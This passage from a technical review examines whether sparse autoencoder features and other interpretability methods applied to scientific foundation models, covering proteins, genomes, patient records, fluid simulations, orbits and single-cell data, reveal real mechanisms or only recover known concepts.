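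In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) adapted the method to short functional motifs. A motif usually covers several nearby amino acids, so they added a loss term that favours features with similar activations at neighbouring positions. They trained the autoencoder on 2.3 million proteins. It expands the 1,280 activations at each amino acid into 40,960 features, of which about 46 are active.

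They then tested the features on 270 motifs that biologists had verified by experiment. The best feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard sparse autoencoder. Choosing the best of 40,960 features for each motif makes some good matches likely by chance, so the 0.88 is probably slightly inflated. The improvement over the standard autoencoder is more convincing because both methods had this advantage.

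One of the features matched 17 different motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. Someone who checked it against only one of them would have given it a misleading name, that of the single motif. The feature was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end but only 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it wasn't simply marking the end of the chain.

About 6,400 features had coherent activations of motif length, while the main database lists only about 350 motifs. Some of the additional features may represent unknown motifs, but about 400 features responded almost entirely to a single kind of amino acid, so they would not count as discoveries.

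Hou and colleagues also searched for features related to how stably a protein folds. Using experimental data on 70% of 412 protein domains, they selected 1,404 features and rebuilt the model's activations from those alone. On the remaining domains, the median correlation between the model's predictions and measured stability was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the original ESM-2. Part of this gain must come from the stability data, which ESM-2 had not received. They used the selected features to design more stable domains, but tested the designs only by computer.

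Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, started with a model already trained for one property. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, useful in medicine if they withstand heat. The researchers retrained a small version of ESM-2 on the melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies, which raised its rank correlation with measured temperatures from 0.695 to 0.780 on 147 others. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on its activations and fitted a linear model that predicts melting temperature from the features. If w_k is the weight of feature k in that model and z_k(p) is its activation at position p, then

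w_k · z_k(p)

shows how much the feature raises or lowers the prediction at that position.

Some of the stabilising features corresponded to known causes of stability, including the sulphur bridges that hold the chain together and a group of four amino acids characteristic of nanobodies. Others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Murakami and colleagues simulated selected mutations atom by atom, and the calculated folding energies supported some of these candidates. The simulation is useful evidence because it is separate from the language model, but it relies on predicted protein structures and approximate forces. Researchers still need to make the mutated nanobodies and heat them to test their stability.

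### Genomes

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter of DNA from genomes across all domains of life. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations produced a feature, number 19,746, that was active on prophages (viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA), even though Evo 2 had been given no labels for them.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested this feature independently on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. They scored it with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses no better than chance. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most of a bacterial genome is not prophage, so a program that never reported one would usually be right. The feature was clearly active on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636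 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples.

It is impressive that a feature learned without labels came so close to the classifier. But the best conventional program for finding prophages scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters to Evo 2's 7 billion, also beat the feature, with a score of 0.658.

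The genome-wide test was also much harder than classifying separate pieces of DNA as viral or bacterial, a test on which Evo 2's classifier scored 0.966. Real genomes contain other mobile stretches of DNA that resemble prophages, and many false alarms occurred in those stretches. A feature that seems specific to one category on chosen examples may therefore respond to a broader category than its name suggests.

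Some of the apparent errors may have been correct predictions. Lindsey and colleagues manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but the reference list did not include, and judged 22 of them likely to be prophages. Those 22 are new hypotheses, but they came from comparing many models' predictions rather than from reading one feature.

### Patient records

The largest clinical study is by Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*. They ran abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients through a different foundation model for each kind of data. They used sparse autoencoders to divide the models' outputs into 4,285 features, then tested whether each feature predicted each of 141 diagnoses one to four years later, a total of 604,185 feature-diagnosis pairs.

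With so many tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 30,000 false positives even if no feature predicted anything. The researchers therefore divided 0.05 by the number of tests and required a p-value below 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. This left 4,463 pairs involving 397 features, which they call concepts. They kept the features fixed and tested the same pairs on other patients. About 69% of the associations recurred in new patients from the same site and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, about 55% of those based on scans and reports recurred.

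Doctors already knew many of the associations. A concept for cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, predicted liver cancer at every site, and one for waste products building up in the blood predicted kidney failure, dialysis and transplants. These rediscoveries are good evidence that the features contain medical information.

A feature can predict a disease without being part of its cause. Cirrhosis often leads to fluid in the abdomen and also to liver cancer, so the fluid predicts the cancer. Holland and colleagues therefore adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, alcohol and the ten most strongly related concepts from other kinds of data. Only 1,198 associations, or 27%, remained. The concept for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations, while the one for cirrhosis kept six of its nine associations with liver disease.

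The most interesting concept is I87, a pattern in scans of the liver and bile ducts that the researchers could not fully describe. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. It often occurred in patients whose gallbladders had been removed, but neither this nor the liver conditions the researchers checked fully explained its predictions. Holland and colleagues suggest that the scan model may have learned a sign of disease that doctors have not recognised. This hypothesis is new but incomplete, because nobody can yet say what a radiologist should look for.

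They also compared the concepts with published knowledge. An AI agent searched 342,647 papers and found 411 markers that they could test in their data. Adding ten Glyph concepts to the published markers for each disease raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis (from 0.673 to 0.706) and was not significant for Alzheimer's disease or dementia.

All the patients had a reason for an abdominal scan, so the associations may differ in healthier people. The diagnoses came from hospital codes, which are often late or missing, and some features may have detected a disease the patient already had. Holland and colleagues say that stronger confirmation would require following new patients and diagnosing them by agreed criteria.

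Early in 2026 the companies Prima Mente and Goodfire made a narrower clinical claim, about Alzheimer's disease. They examined a model that detects the disease from DNA fragments in the blood, found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, and proposed these lengths as a new class of biomarker. This hypothesis is much clearer than I87, and other laboratories can test it directly because fragment length is easy to measure without the model. However, a difference in length between patients and healthy people could also come from age, other illnesses or the way a clinic handles its blood samples.

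### Fluid simulations

Physics should suit this method because researchers already know the equations and can compare features with them. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, examined Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from plasmas to ordinary fluids. They focused on one of the simplest kinds, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form whirls. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on a middle layer and kept the 32 most active features at each point.

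They ranked the features by how closely their total activation followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is rotating:

E = ∫ |ω|² dx

where ω is the local rate of rotation. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. When they shuffled the enstrophy values, 99% of the correlations were below 0.30, so the result looks significant. But so many other features also passed this threshold (about 10% according to the text and 6% according to a caption) that following enstrophy did little to set any one feature apart.

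Shuffling is also a weak control here because enstrophy and the activations both change gradually, and two quantities that drift over time can correlate strongly even when they are otherwise unrelated. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was 0.50, just above the threshold of 0.48.

Maps of individual features were no clearer. Early in two of the simulations, the same features were active in the same kinds of places, such as the channels between layers. Later these patterns faded, moved or changed completely, even around similar whirls. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not match the features to standard physical quantities. They acknowledge that the problem may be their autoencoder or their choice of layer rather than Walrus. In an earlier study of the same model, Rio Fear, Miles Cranmer and colleagues reported steering its simulations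 by adding directions to its activations. Walrus may therefore represent some physical concepts in a form that this autoencoder missed.

### Photographs of fish and butterflies

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with images, where people can easily see what a feature responds to. They trained an autoencoder, without labels for body parts, on the activations of DINOv3, a general image model, for about 56,000 photographs of fish. They then looked for features that matched ten parts experts had marked in other photographs, and found a reasonably good match for seven. Common parts were easier to recover than rare ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a rare new trait.

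The butterfly test was closer to a real scientific question. Some species of *Heliconius* butterflies have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades finding small differences between them. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on about 25,000 butterfly photographs and ranked the features by how well they separated two lookalikes:

selectivity = 2 · |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

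Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs of each butterfly, and U is the number of pairs, made up of one photograph of each, in which the photograph of the first butterfly activates the feature more strongly. The selectivity is 1 if this happens in every pair, so that U equals n₁n₂, and 0 if it happens in half of them.

A butterfly expert examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of lookalikes. The top feature always corresponded to a known difference, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch, and so did 60–100% of the top five. Similar features ranked highly in other autoencoders the researchers trained. The researchers claim only to have rediscovered known traits. The same procedure could turn up new ones, but the species labels would not show whether a feature that distinguished a pair came from the butterflies themselves or from something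 else, such as how the photographs were taken.

### Recovery, hypothesis or confirmation

Most of this work has recovered known concepts. Several studies also proposed something new, but none of the proposals had been confirmed by a laboratory experiment or a trial:

| Case | Known concepts recovered | New hypothesis proposed | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPLM | Binding sites, motifs, domains | Labels missing from databases | Comparison with known proteins |
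| InterProt | Causes of protein stability | – | – |
| Gujral, Berger and colleagues | Protein families and functions | – | – |
| MotifAE | Known motifs and domains | Possible new motifs, more stable designs | Computer tests of the designs |
| Nanobodies | Sulphur bridges, characteristic amino acids | Further stabilising amino acids | Atom-by-atom simulation |
| Evo 2's prophage feature | Prophages | – | – |
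| Glyph | Complications of liver, kidney and heart disease | I87 as a general sign of disease risk | Records from other patients and sites |
| Alzheimer's blood test | – | DNA fragment length as a biomarker | Patient data |
| Walrus | No stable match | – | – |
| Fish and butterflies | Body parts, wing traits | – | – |

Attribution has a better record so far than feature studies, because laboratory experiments supported both BPNet's findings and the new group of antibiotics. But feature studies are newer, and most ended with a list of features, so the difference partly reflects what researchers have tested.

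### Would the same features appear again?

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large autoencoders on the same language model activations with different random seeds, and only about 30% of the features were shared. Hu and colleagues cite related work in which individual features were unstable but the groups of directions they covered were reproducible. A concept might therefore be real even if each autoencoder splits it into different features.

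The penalty on z is one reason for this. Suppose two signs of disease have directions at right angles but nearly always occur together with equal strength. Two separate features, each with activation 1, add 2 to the penalty. One combined feature pointing between them adds only about 1.41, so training favours it even if the two signs have different causes. Holland and colleagues found some features that seemed to need a combination of findings to describe. They could not tell whether the foundation model had mixed these findings, the autoencoder had failed to separate them, or the findings tended to occur in the same patients.

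Testing Glyph at other hospitals shows that the I87 measurement predicts disease in new patients. Because every site used the same foundation models and the same trained autoencoders, these tests do not show whether I87 is a stable unit or one of many ways to divide the scan model's activations. Retraining the autoencoder several times would show which it is.

### Features in untrained networks

Some features may come from the data and the autoencoder rather than from the model's training. In another 2025 study, Thomas Heap, Laurence Aitchison and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated descriptions fitted these features about as well as features from trained models. This can happen because each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and some trace of that list can survive random calculations. The 400 or so MotifAE features that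 respond to a single kind of amino acid could arise in the same way.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar control, training simple classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA using the activations of genome models, then repeating this with randomly weighted copies of the models. For GENERanno, the Matthews correlation was 0.979 with the trained model and 0.418 with random weights. For Nucleotide Transformer, the scores were 0.951 and 0.583. The models clearly learned a great deal in training, but someone who saw only a score of 0.5 might have taken it as evidence of learning, when random weights can produce a similar score.

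### Simpler methods and doubtful benchmarks

If researchers already have labels for a concept, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, directly on a model's activations. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes with classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features on 113 datasets and found that the features gave no consistent advantage. The result for Evo 2's prophage feature is consistent with this finding.

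This matters less for discovery, since nobody can label examples of a concept that they have not thought of. The fair comparison is with other methods that need no labels. Beattie and colleagues compared several on everyday scenes. For each kind of object, they measured how precisely the best component picked it out. A basic sparse autoencoder averaged 0.224 on a scale up to 1, an improved autoencoder averaged 0.389, and principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, averaged 0.093. But plain clustering scored higher than the basic autoencoder, 0.795 to 0.748, on the purity of each component's top examples.

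Even the tests that researchers use to improve sparse autoencoders are questionable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests for language models. Two of its measures are meant to show whether ablating a few features removes one concept and spares others. Both gave worse scores at some settings as an autoencoder received more training. One varied by 23% when Chanin reran it on the same autoencoder with different random seeds.

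He also trained four similar versions of an autoencoder three times each. On several measures, a different version scored best in each of the three runs. Even the most reliable measure, which used the same 113 datasets as Kantamneni and his colleagues, separated similar versions poorly. A small improvement on one run of such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new method finds better features. The large gap between MotifAE and a standard autoencoder on known motifs is more persuasive, partly because biologists established those motifs independently.

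Average scores can also hide the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders on language models and measured each feature's share of the total activation. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, made up 7.8% of the total, and in some autoencoders they made up more than 30%. The features with the largest shares tended to be harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so inspecting a random selection of features would give too favourable an impression.

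### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original problem had been misdiagnosed. He had helped establish the older view by co-writing a well-known 2020 study of neurons in image models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He apparently counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles.

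Cammarata reinterprets the neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. He thinks many neurons start by responding to one pattern and come to respond to related ones during training. For instance, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". If he is right, much of what looked like superposition was a failure to find the right description.

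The 90% figure is not comparable with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that an automated method could interpret in 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. The earlier figure came from an older model, different tools and a different standard. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *I Can See Everything*, though he calls the work solid. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error should be only about four percentage points, so the doubt is about whether the neurons were judged correctly.

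Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that deliberately splits one neuron's behaviour into several meanings, such as words about causes and words used as prepositions. Using a different definition, another researcher might describe the same neuron as having one main meaning with an offshoot. A stricter test would be to write down the description first, then use it to predict which new inputs will and won't activate the neuron, including inputs chosen to make the description fail.

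Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture, because a neuron may do something different in combination with others. Likewise, in the example with three concepts and two neurons, a correct description of each neuron would not by itself reveal the third direction.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and no technical paper had yet appeared. His published examples come from image and language models, so it is unclear how far the claim applies to models of proteins or genomes. InterPLM found that sparse autoencoder features matched biological annotations much better than neurons did. Repeating that comparison with positive and negative poles treated separately and with broader descriptions would show whether protein models are an exception.

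## Whether the model has learned how the world works

Attribution scores and internal features describe a trained model rather than the world. Posner and colleagues see this as the basic limitation of using interpretability to make discoveries. A model might predict a phenomenon well without containing the mechanism that produces it, and then even a perfect account of the model would not reveal that mechanism. Planetary orbits are a good test of whether this happens, because physicists already know the mechanism.

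### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be but don't explain why it moves that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also accounts for tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force.

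They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that predicted no movement.

Vafa and colleagues investigated what the network had learned by examining its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some answers when the data allow several. For example, given the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), one program might draw a straight line through all three and another a wave, and their predictions would differ at x = 2.5.

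Their test, the inductive bias probe, starts from a hypothesis about the state φ(x), which is everything about an input x that should matter. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. For each task, they retrain the network briefly on a few examples and record its answers for other inputs. If the network relies on the state, it should give inputs with the same state the same answer in every task.

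The board game Othello gives a simple version, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Here the state is the board, and each invented task assigns a random yes or no to every board. If m(x) is the retrained network's answer, the two scores are

R = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Vafa and colleagues rescale R and D so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.703 for R and 0.624 for D. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training had not improved either score. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. The transformer had still learned something useful about the board. When the researchers retrained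 it to predict which colour had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier training on Othello.

For orbits, they used 100 invented tasks with 100 examples each. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then retrained it to predict the force on a planet and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, PySR returned five different formulas, including

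F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five did not contain the distance r. PySR found Newton's law every time from the output of a simple program that received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples.

The network did not apply Newton's law, but it is less clear that it behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, as Vafa and colleagues conclude. All five formulas describe the same retrained network at different randomly chosen points, and PySR returns a formula even when no short one fits. The formulas may therefore disagree because the network's predictions follow no short law.

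The comparison program also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct force values from each test system, but the network still had to store the right scale for each system in its weights. Their additional experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass is fairer, because the motion of such a pair reveals both masses. PySR then found F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which correctly weakens with distance but is still the wrong law.

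They also gave five orbits, each with ten correct force values, to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, the models are now out of date, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Vafa and colleagues' training setup caused the failure, and that three simple changes correct it.

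The original network did not receive positions as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly. The best linear readout of position from these lists had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. In a smaller experiment with sine waves, the error followed

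1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training positions. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The first change was to drop the bins and use plain coordinates.

With plain coordinates, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tried.

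The remaining change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)

where r is the planet's position. The first two terms continue its motion in a straight line, and a(t) is its acceleration, the force divided by its mass. Only two past positions appear in the formula, so Liu and colleagues restricted the network to two. A linear readout of its activations then recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a network that saw 100 positions. The network with 100 positions instead contained the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998.

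The formula also makes the result less surprising, because a network given only two positions has to compute something close to a(t) to predict accurately. In these simulations every planet orbits an identical sun, so a(t) depends only on the planet's position. The network therefore never had to learn the part of Newton's law that describes how the force depends on mass.

Liu and colleagues relied on linear readouts, but Saha and colleagues found that a network can contain information it hardly uses. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for and that their network does not output a law.

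The model with the longer context also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than an acceleration estimated from two. A scientist who chose the model with the smallest error would have chosen Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's mechanics. Someone studying an unknown system could still try short contexts by assuming that the present state determines what happens next. This assumption is much weaker than the physical laws that Lemos and Cranmer built into their network, but it still comes from the scientist, not the orbits.

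### Genes that rise and fall together

Biologists face a similar problem with single-cell foundation models, which learn from atlases that record how active thousands of genes are in each of millions of cells. Two of the best known, Geneformer and scGPT, each learned from at least 30 million cells by predicting part of a cell's gene activity from the rest. To do this well, a model must learn which genes are co-expressed, meaning their activity rises and falls together. But co-expressed genes may not control each other, since a third gene may control both.

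Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and obtained more than 107,000 features. He had set the number of features in each layer at four times the number of activations, so the total is not a count of the concepts in the models. For each feature, he used five biological databases to check whether its 20 most strongly associated genes had more in common than expected by chance. Depending on the layer, 29–59% of features matched at least one entry, such as cell division or DNA repair.

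Some of these features also affect Geneformer's predictions. When Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-labelled features one at a time, predictions for genes that matched the feature's label typically changed 2.36 times as much as those for other genes. He found no such selectivity in scGPT, but he had to use placeholder values for gene activity in that test.

To look for regulation, he used an experiment in which biologists had silenced genes one at a time in leukaemia cells with CRISPRi, a form of CRISPR that turns a gene down without cutting it. He ran the altered cells through Geneformer and compared its features with those for normal cells. Silencing 92 of the 100 genes changed at least one feature. But of the 48 genes that code for transcription factors with known target genes, only three changed features that matched those targets when silenced.

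Retraining the autoencoder on several tissues raised the number to five, but none of the original three was among them, so the small improvement could be chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not the autoencoder. The test could still underestimate the model, because silencing a gene changed fewer than three features on average, which left few chances for a match, and the database contains only a fraction of real targets. It would help to know how often the changes measured in the cells themselves match the database. If they also rarely match, the low score is weak evidence about Geneformer.

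In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated features in one layer and recorded which features changed in later layers, finding 96,892 links. Some resembled textbook biology, such as a chain from DNA damage to halted cell division. The two models shared 1,142 links between biological processes, 10.6 times as many as expected by chance. But both models learned from co-expression data, so both could contain a link that isn't causal in cells.

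How orderly the biology looks also depends partly on the choice of autoencoder. In Geneformer, 52.9% of links between labelled features joined two that shared a biological label. With an autoencoder trained on several tissues, the figure was 68.8%, and it barely changed with different input cells.

Kendiukhov then turned the links into predictions about individual genes and compared them with measurements from the silencing experiment. The predicted direction of change was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, against the 50% he takes as chance. The predicted and measured sizes of the changes were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.038. For 36 of 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included more responsive genes than expected at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, which about 30 would pass by chance.

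Even the 56.4% may overstate how well the links predict the direction of change. In about 80% of the links in the main Geneformer test, ablating one feature weakened the other. If 60% of the measured changes were also decreases, predictions paired with genes at random would be right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. A better baseline would keep the proportions of increases and decreases and shuffle the genes.

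*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports more mixed results with a different method, using scGPT together with a network that predicts responses to genetic changes. The combined model distinguished the effects of different changes well. The attribution scores for individual input genes recovered some direct regulatory links but had little relation to whether a gene's activity rose or fell. The scores for the input specifying which genetic change was made matched regulation better, as did the results of rerunning the model without that input.

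### Simple baselines for silencing genes

A model that had learned how gene regulation works should be good at predicting the effects of changing a gene's activity. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven did better. Geneformer and scGPT were among the five foundation models, according to *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026).

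For a change to two genes at once, one baseline just adds the separate effects:

Δ_AB = Δ_A + Δ_B

Here Δ_A is the measured change in every gene's activity after a change to gene A alone. The rule ignores interactions between genes. If A and B can each do the other's job, silencing either one alone has no effect, so the rule predicts no effect from silencing both, even though the job would then go undone. For genes that were never altered in the training data, another baseline predicts the average of that data. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) notes that the deep models often failed to beat even this average.

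These baselines do well partly because many genetic changes have similar effects. For example, silencing almost any essential gene might put a cell under stress. Researchers often score a prediction by correlating the predicted change from normal cells with the measured change. If a response shared by all the experiments accounts for 80% of the variation, and the rest is specific to each gene, predicting only the shared part gives a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89. *Systema*, by Viñas Torné and colleagues, found that simple averages performed about as well as scGPT and two other methods on ten datasets.

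Miller and colleagues replied in a 2025 preprint, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, that the poor results came largely from the metrics, not the models. Predicting the average response scores well if the metric gives most weight to genes that hardly respond or that respond to every perturbation. *Diversity by Design* (2025) therefore proposes placing each score on a scale between the score of a prediction known to be uninformative and that of one known to be good. It also recommends giving more weight in training to the genes that matter biologically, because ordinary training encourages models to predict nearly the same response for every perturbation.

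The dispute remains unsettled, according to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, which recommends that researchers choose metrics to suit the intended use. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no design was best across all datasets and metrics. Models that organised cells well by type did not necessarily predict the effects of genetic changes well.

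Better metrics could show that a model predicts effects specific to each gene, but not how it does so. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) examined a network that makes such predictions from a foundation model's output. For each genetic change, the network's first attention layer added nearly the same list of numbers to every cell. The network's accuracy depended on how closely the new response resembled responses in its training data, and it fell steadily for genes less like those in training. A laboratory could use that similarity to decide which predictions to trust, but the network is least reliable for unfamiliar genes, where knowing the mechanism would be most useful.

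### Why prediction does not determine the mechanism

More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Suppose two hidden quantities, z₁ and z₂, vary independently with a normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and together they produce everything a scientist observes. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent, with the same normal distribution. A model based on u₁ and u₂ can recover z₁ and z₂ by arithmetic, so it fits any number of observations exactly as well as a model based on the z's. If the z's are the real causes, each u mixes them. The same method works for other continuous distributions if we stretch each variable until it is normal, rotate as above, and then undo the stretching.

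In 2019 Francesco Locatello, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proved that no method can recover independent hidden variables from unlabelled observations unless it makes assumptions about the model or the data. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at a time, but nature may not be structured this way.

Experiments can provide some of the missing information. Suppose the activities of genes A and B have a correlation of 0.8, measured in standard deviations from their averages. Three simple linear arrangements produce exactly the same observations, but they predict different results when someone forces one gene down to −3:

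| Arrangement | Average of B when A is forced to −3 | Average of A when B is forced to −3 |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B | −2.4 | 0 |
| B controls A | 0 | −2.4 |
| A third gene controls both | 0 | 0 |

A scientist can distinguish the three with the two experiments, but not with an atlas of undisturbed cells. Experiments can also help find hidden variables. If a treatment changes z₁ but not z₂, both u₁ and u₂ change. A scientist who expects each treatment to affect few causes would then prefer the z's, though this expectation is an assumption.

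Experiments don't remove all the ambiguity. If gene A controls gene C and C controls gene B, silencing A lowers B just as it would if A controlled B directly. Kendiukhov points out that the silencing data come from cells that have already settled into a new state, which can make immediate effects hard to tell from later ones. The treatment may also affect genes other than its target. Posner and colleagues note that most methods for finding causes start from a fixed list of variables, but with images and sequences a scientist must first work out what the variables are.

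### A defence of partial explanations

In December 2024 Nick Oh argued that scientists can draw conclusions from an explained model without first knowing that it contains the real mechanism, though these results might suggest otherwise. He holds that a post-hoc explanation can help justify a scientific claim even if it is partial and approximate, as long as researchers say where it is approximate and test the claim empirically. Scientists already use the ideal gas law this way. The law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it describes real gases well at low pressure, and physicists know roughly where it stops working.

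The orbit experiments fit this defence quite well. A physicist who found the ellipse inside Liu and colleagues' long-context network could justifiably claim that planets like those in the data move in ellipses. The claim would be true, and the physicist could test it against any new orbit. The same evidence would not support a claim about force. Similarly, Kendiukhov's features can support the claim that certain genes tend to be active together, but not the claim that one controls another.

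Oh's defence depends on knowing the limits within which an explanation holds, and researchers cannot learn these from the model alone. Physicists learned the limits of the ideal gas law by measuring gases at high pressure. If researchers have to test a model's explanation in the same way, much of the justification for it comes from the tests. Duede's argument about discovery and justification leads to the same conclusion. The explanation still contributes by identifying which claim to test and under what conditions.

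### Evidence that would support a claim about nature

Suppose a feature study suggests that gene A switches on gene B. Ablation can show that the model relies on A when it predicts B. But if a plain table of correlations would have suggested the same pair, the model's success gives no extra reason to believe that A switches on B.

The next step is to find an experiment in which the rival explanations predict different results, and to write down the predictions beforehand. Silencing A and then B would distinguish the three arrangements in the table. If B changed within hours of silencing A, before other genes had time to respond, an indirect route would be less likely. Biologists could also remove the site near B where A's protein attaches and leave A intact. If B then stopped responding to A, that would be strong evidence that A controls it directly. Avsec and colleagues ran a test of this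 kind when they made single-letter changes in living cells.

A simulation could test the orbit models by doubling the sun's mass halfway through an orbit, or by sending a second star past the planet. A network that only continues the old ellipse should fail at once, while one that has learned how force depends on mass and distance should need only a few examples to adjust. If a network passed this test, symbolic regression on its force predictions should also give the same formula from one sample to the next.

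Sometimes no feasible experiment can distinguish between the rival explanations. Researchers cannot, for instance, silence genes one at a time in a living patient or change the mass of a star. They can still claim whatever the remaining explanations have in common, such as that two genes are active together in a certain disease, and leave open which of them, if either, controls the other.

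## AI research systems that work in separate, recorded steps

Some AI systems now propose explanations and test them against data with little human help. Many of these systems are divided into modules that each handle one stage of research, such as searching the literature, forming a hypothesis, writing code, analysing results or drafting the report. The modules pass each other text, programs and tables, which people can read, whereas the subnetworks of a modular neural network exchange activations.

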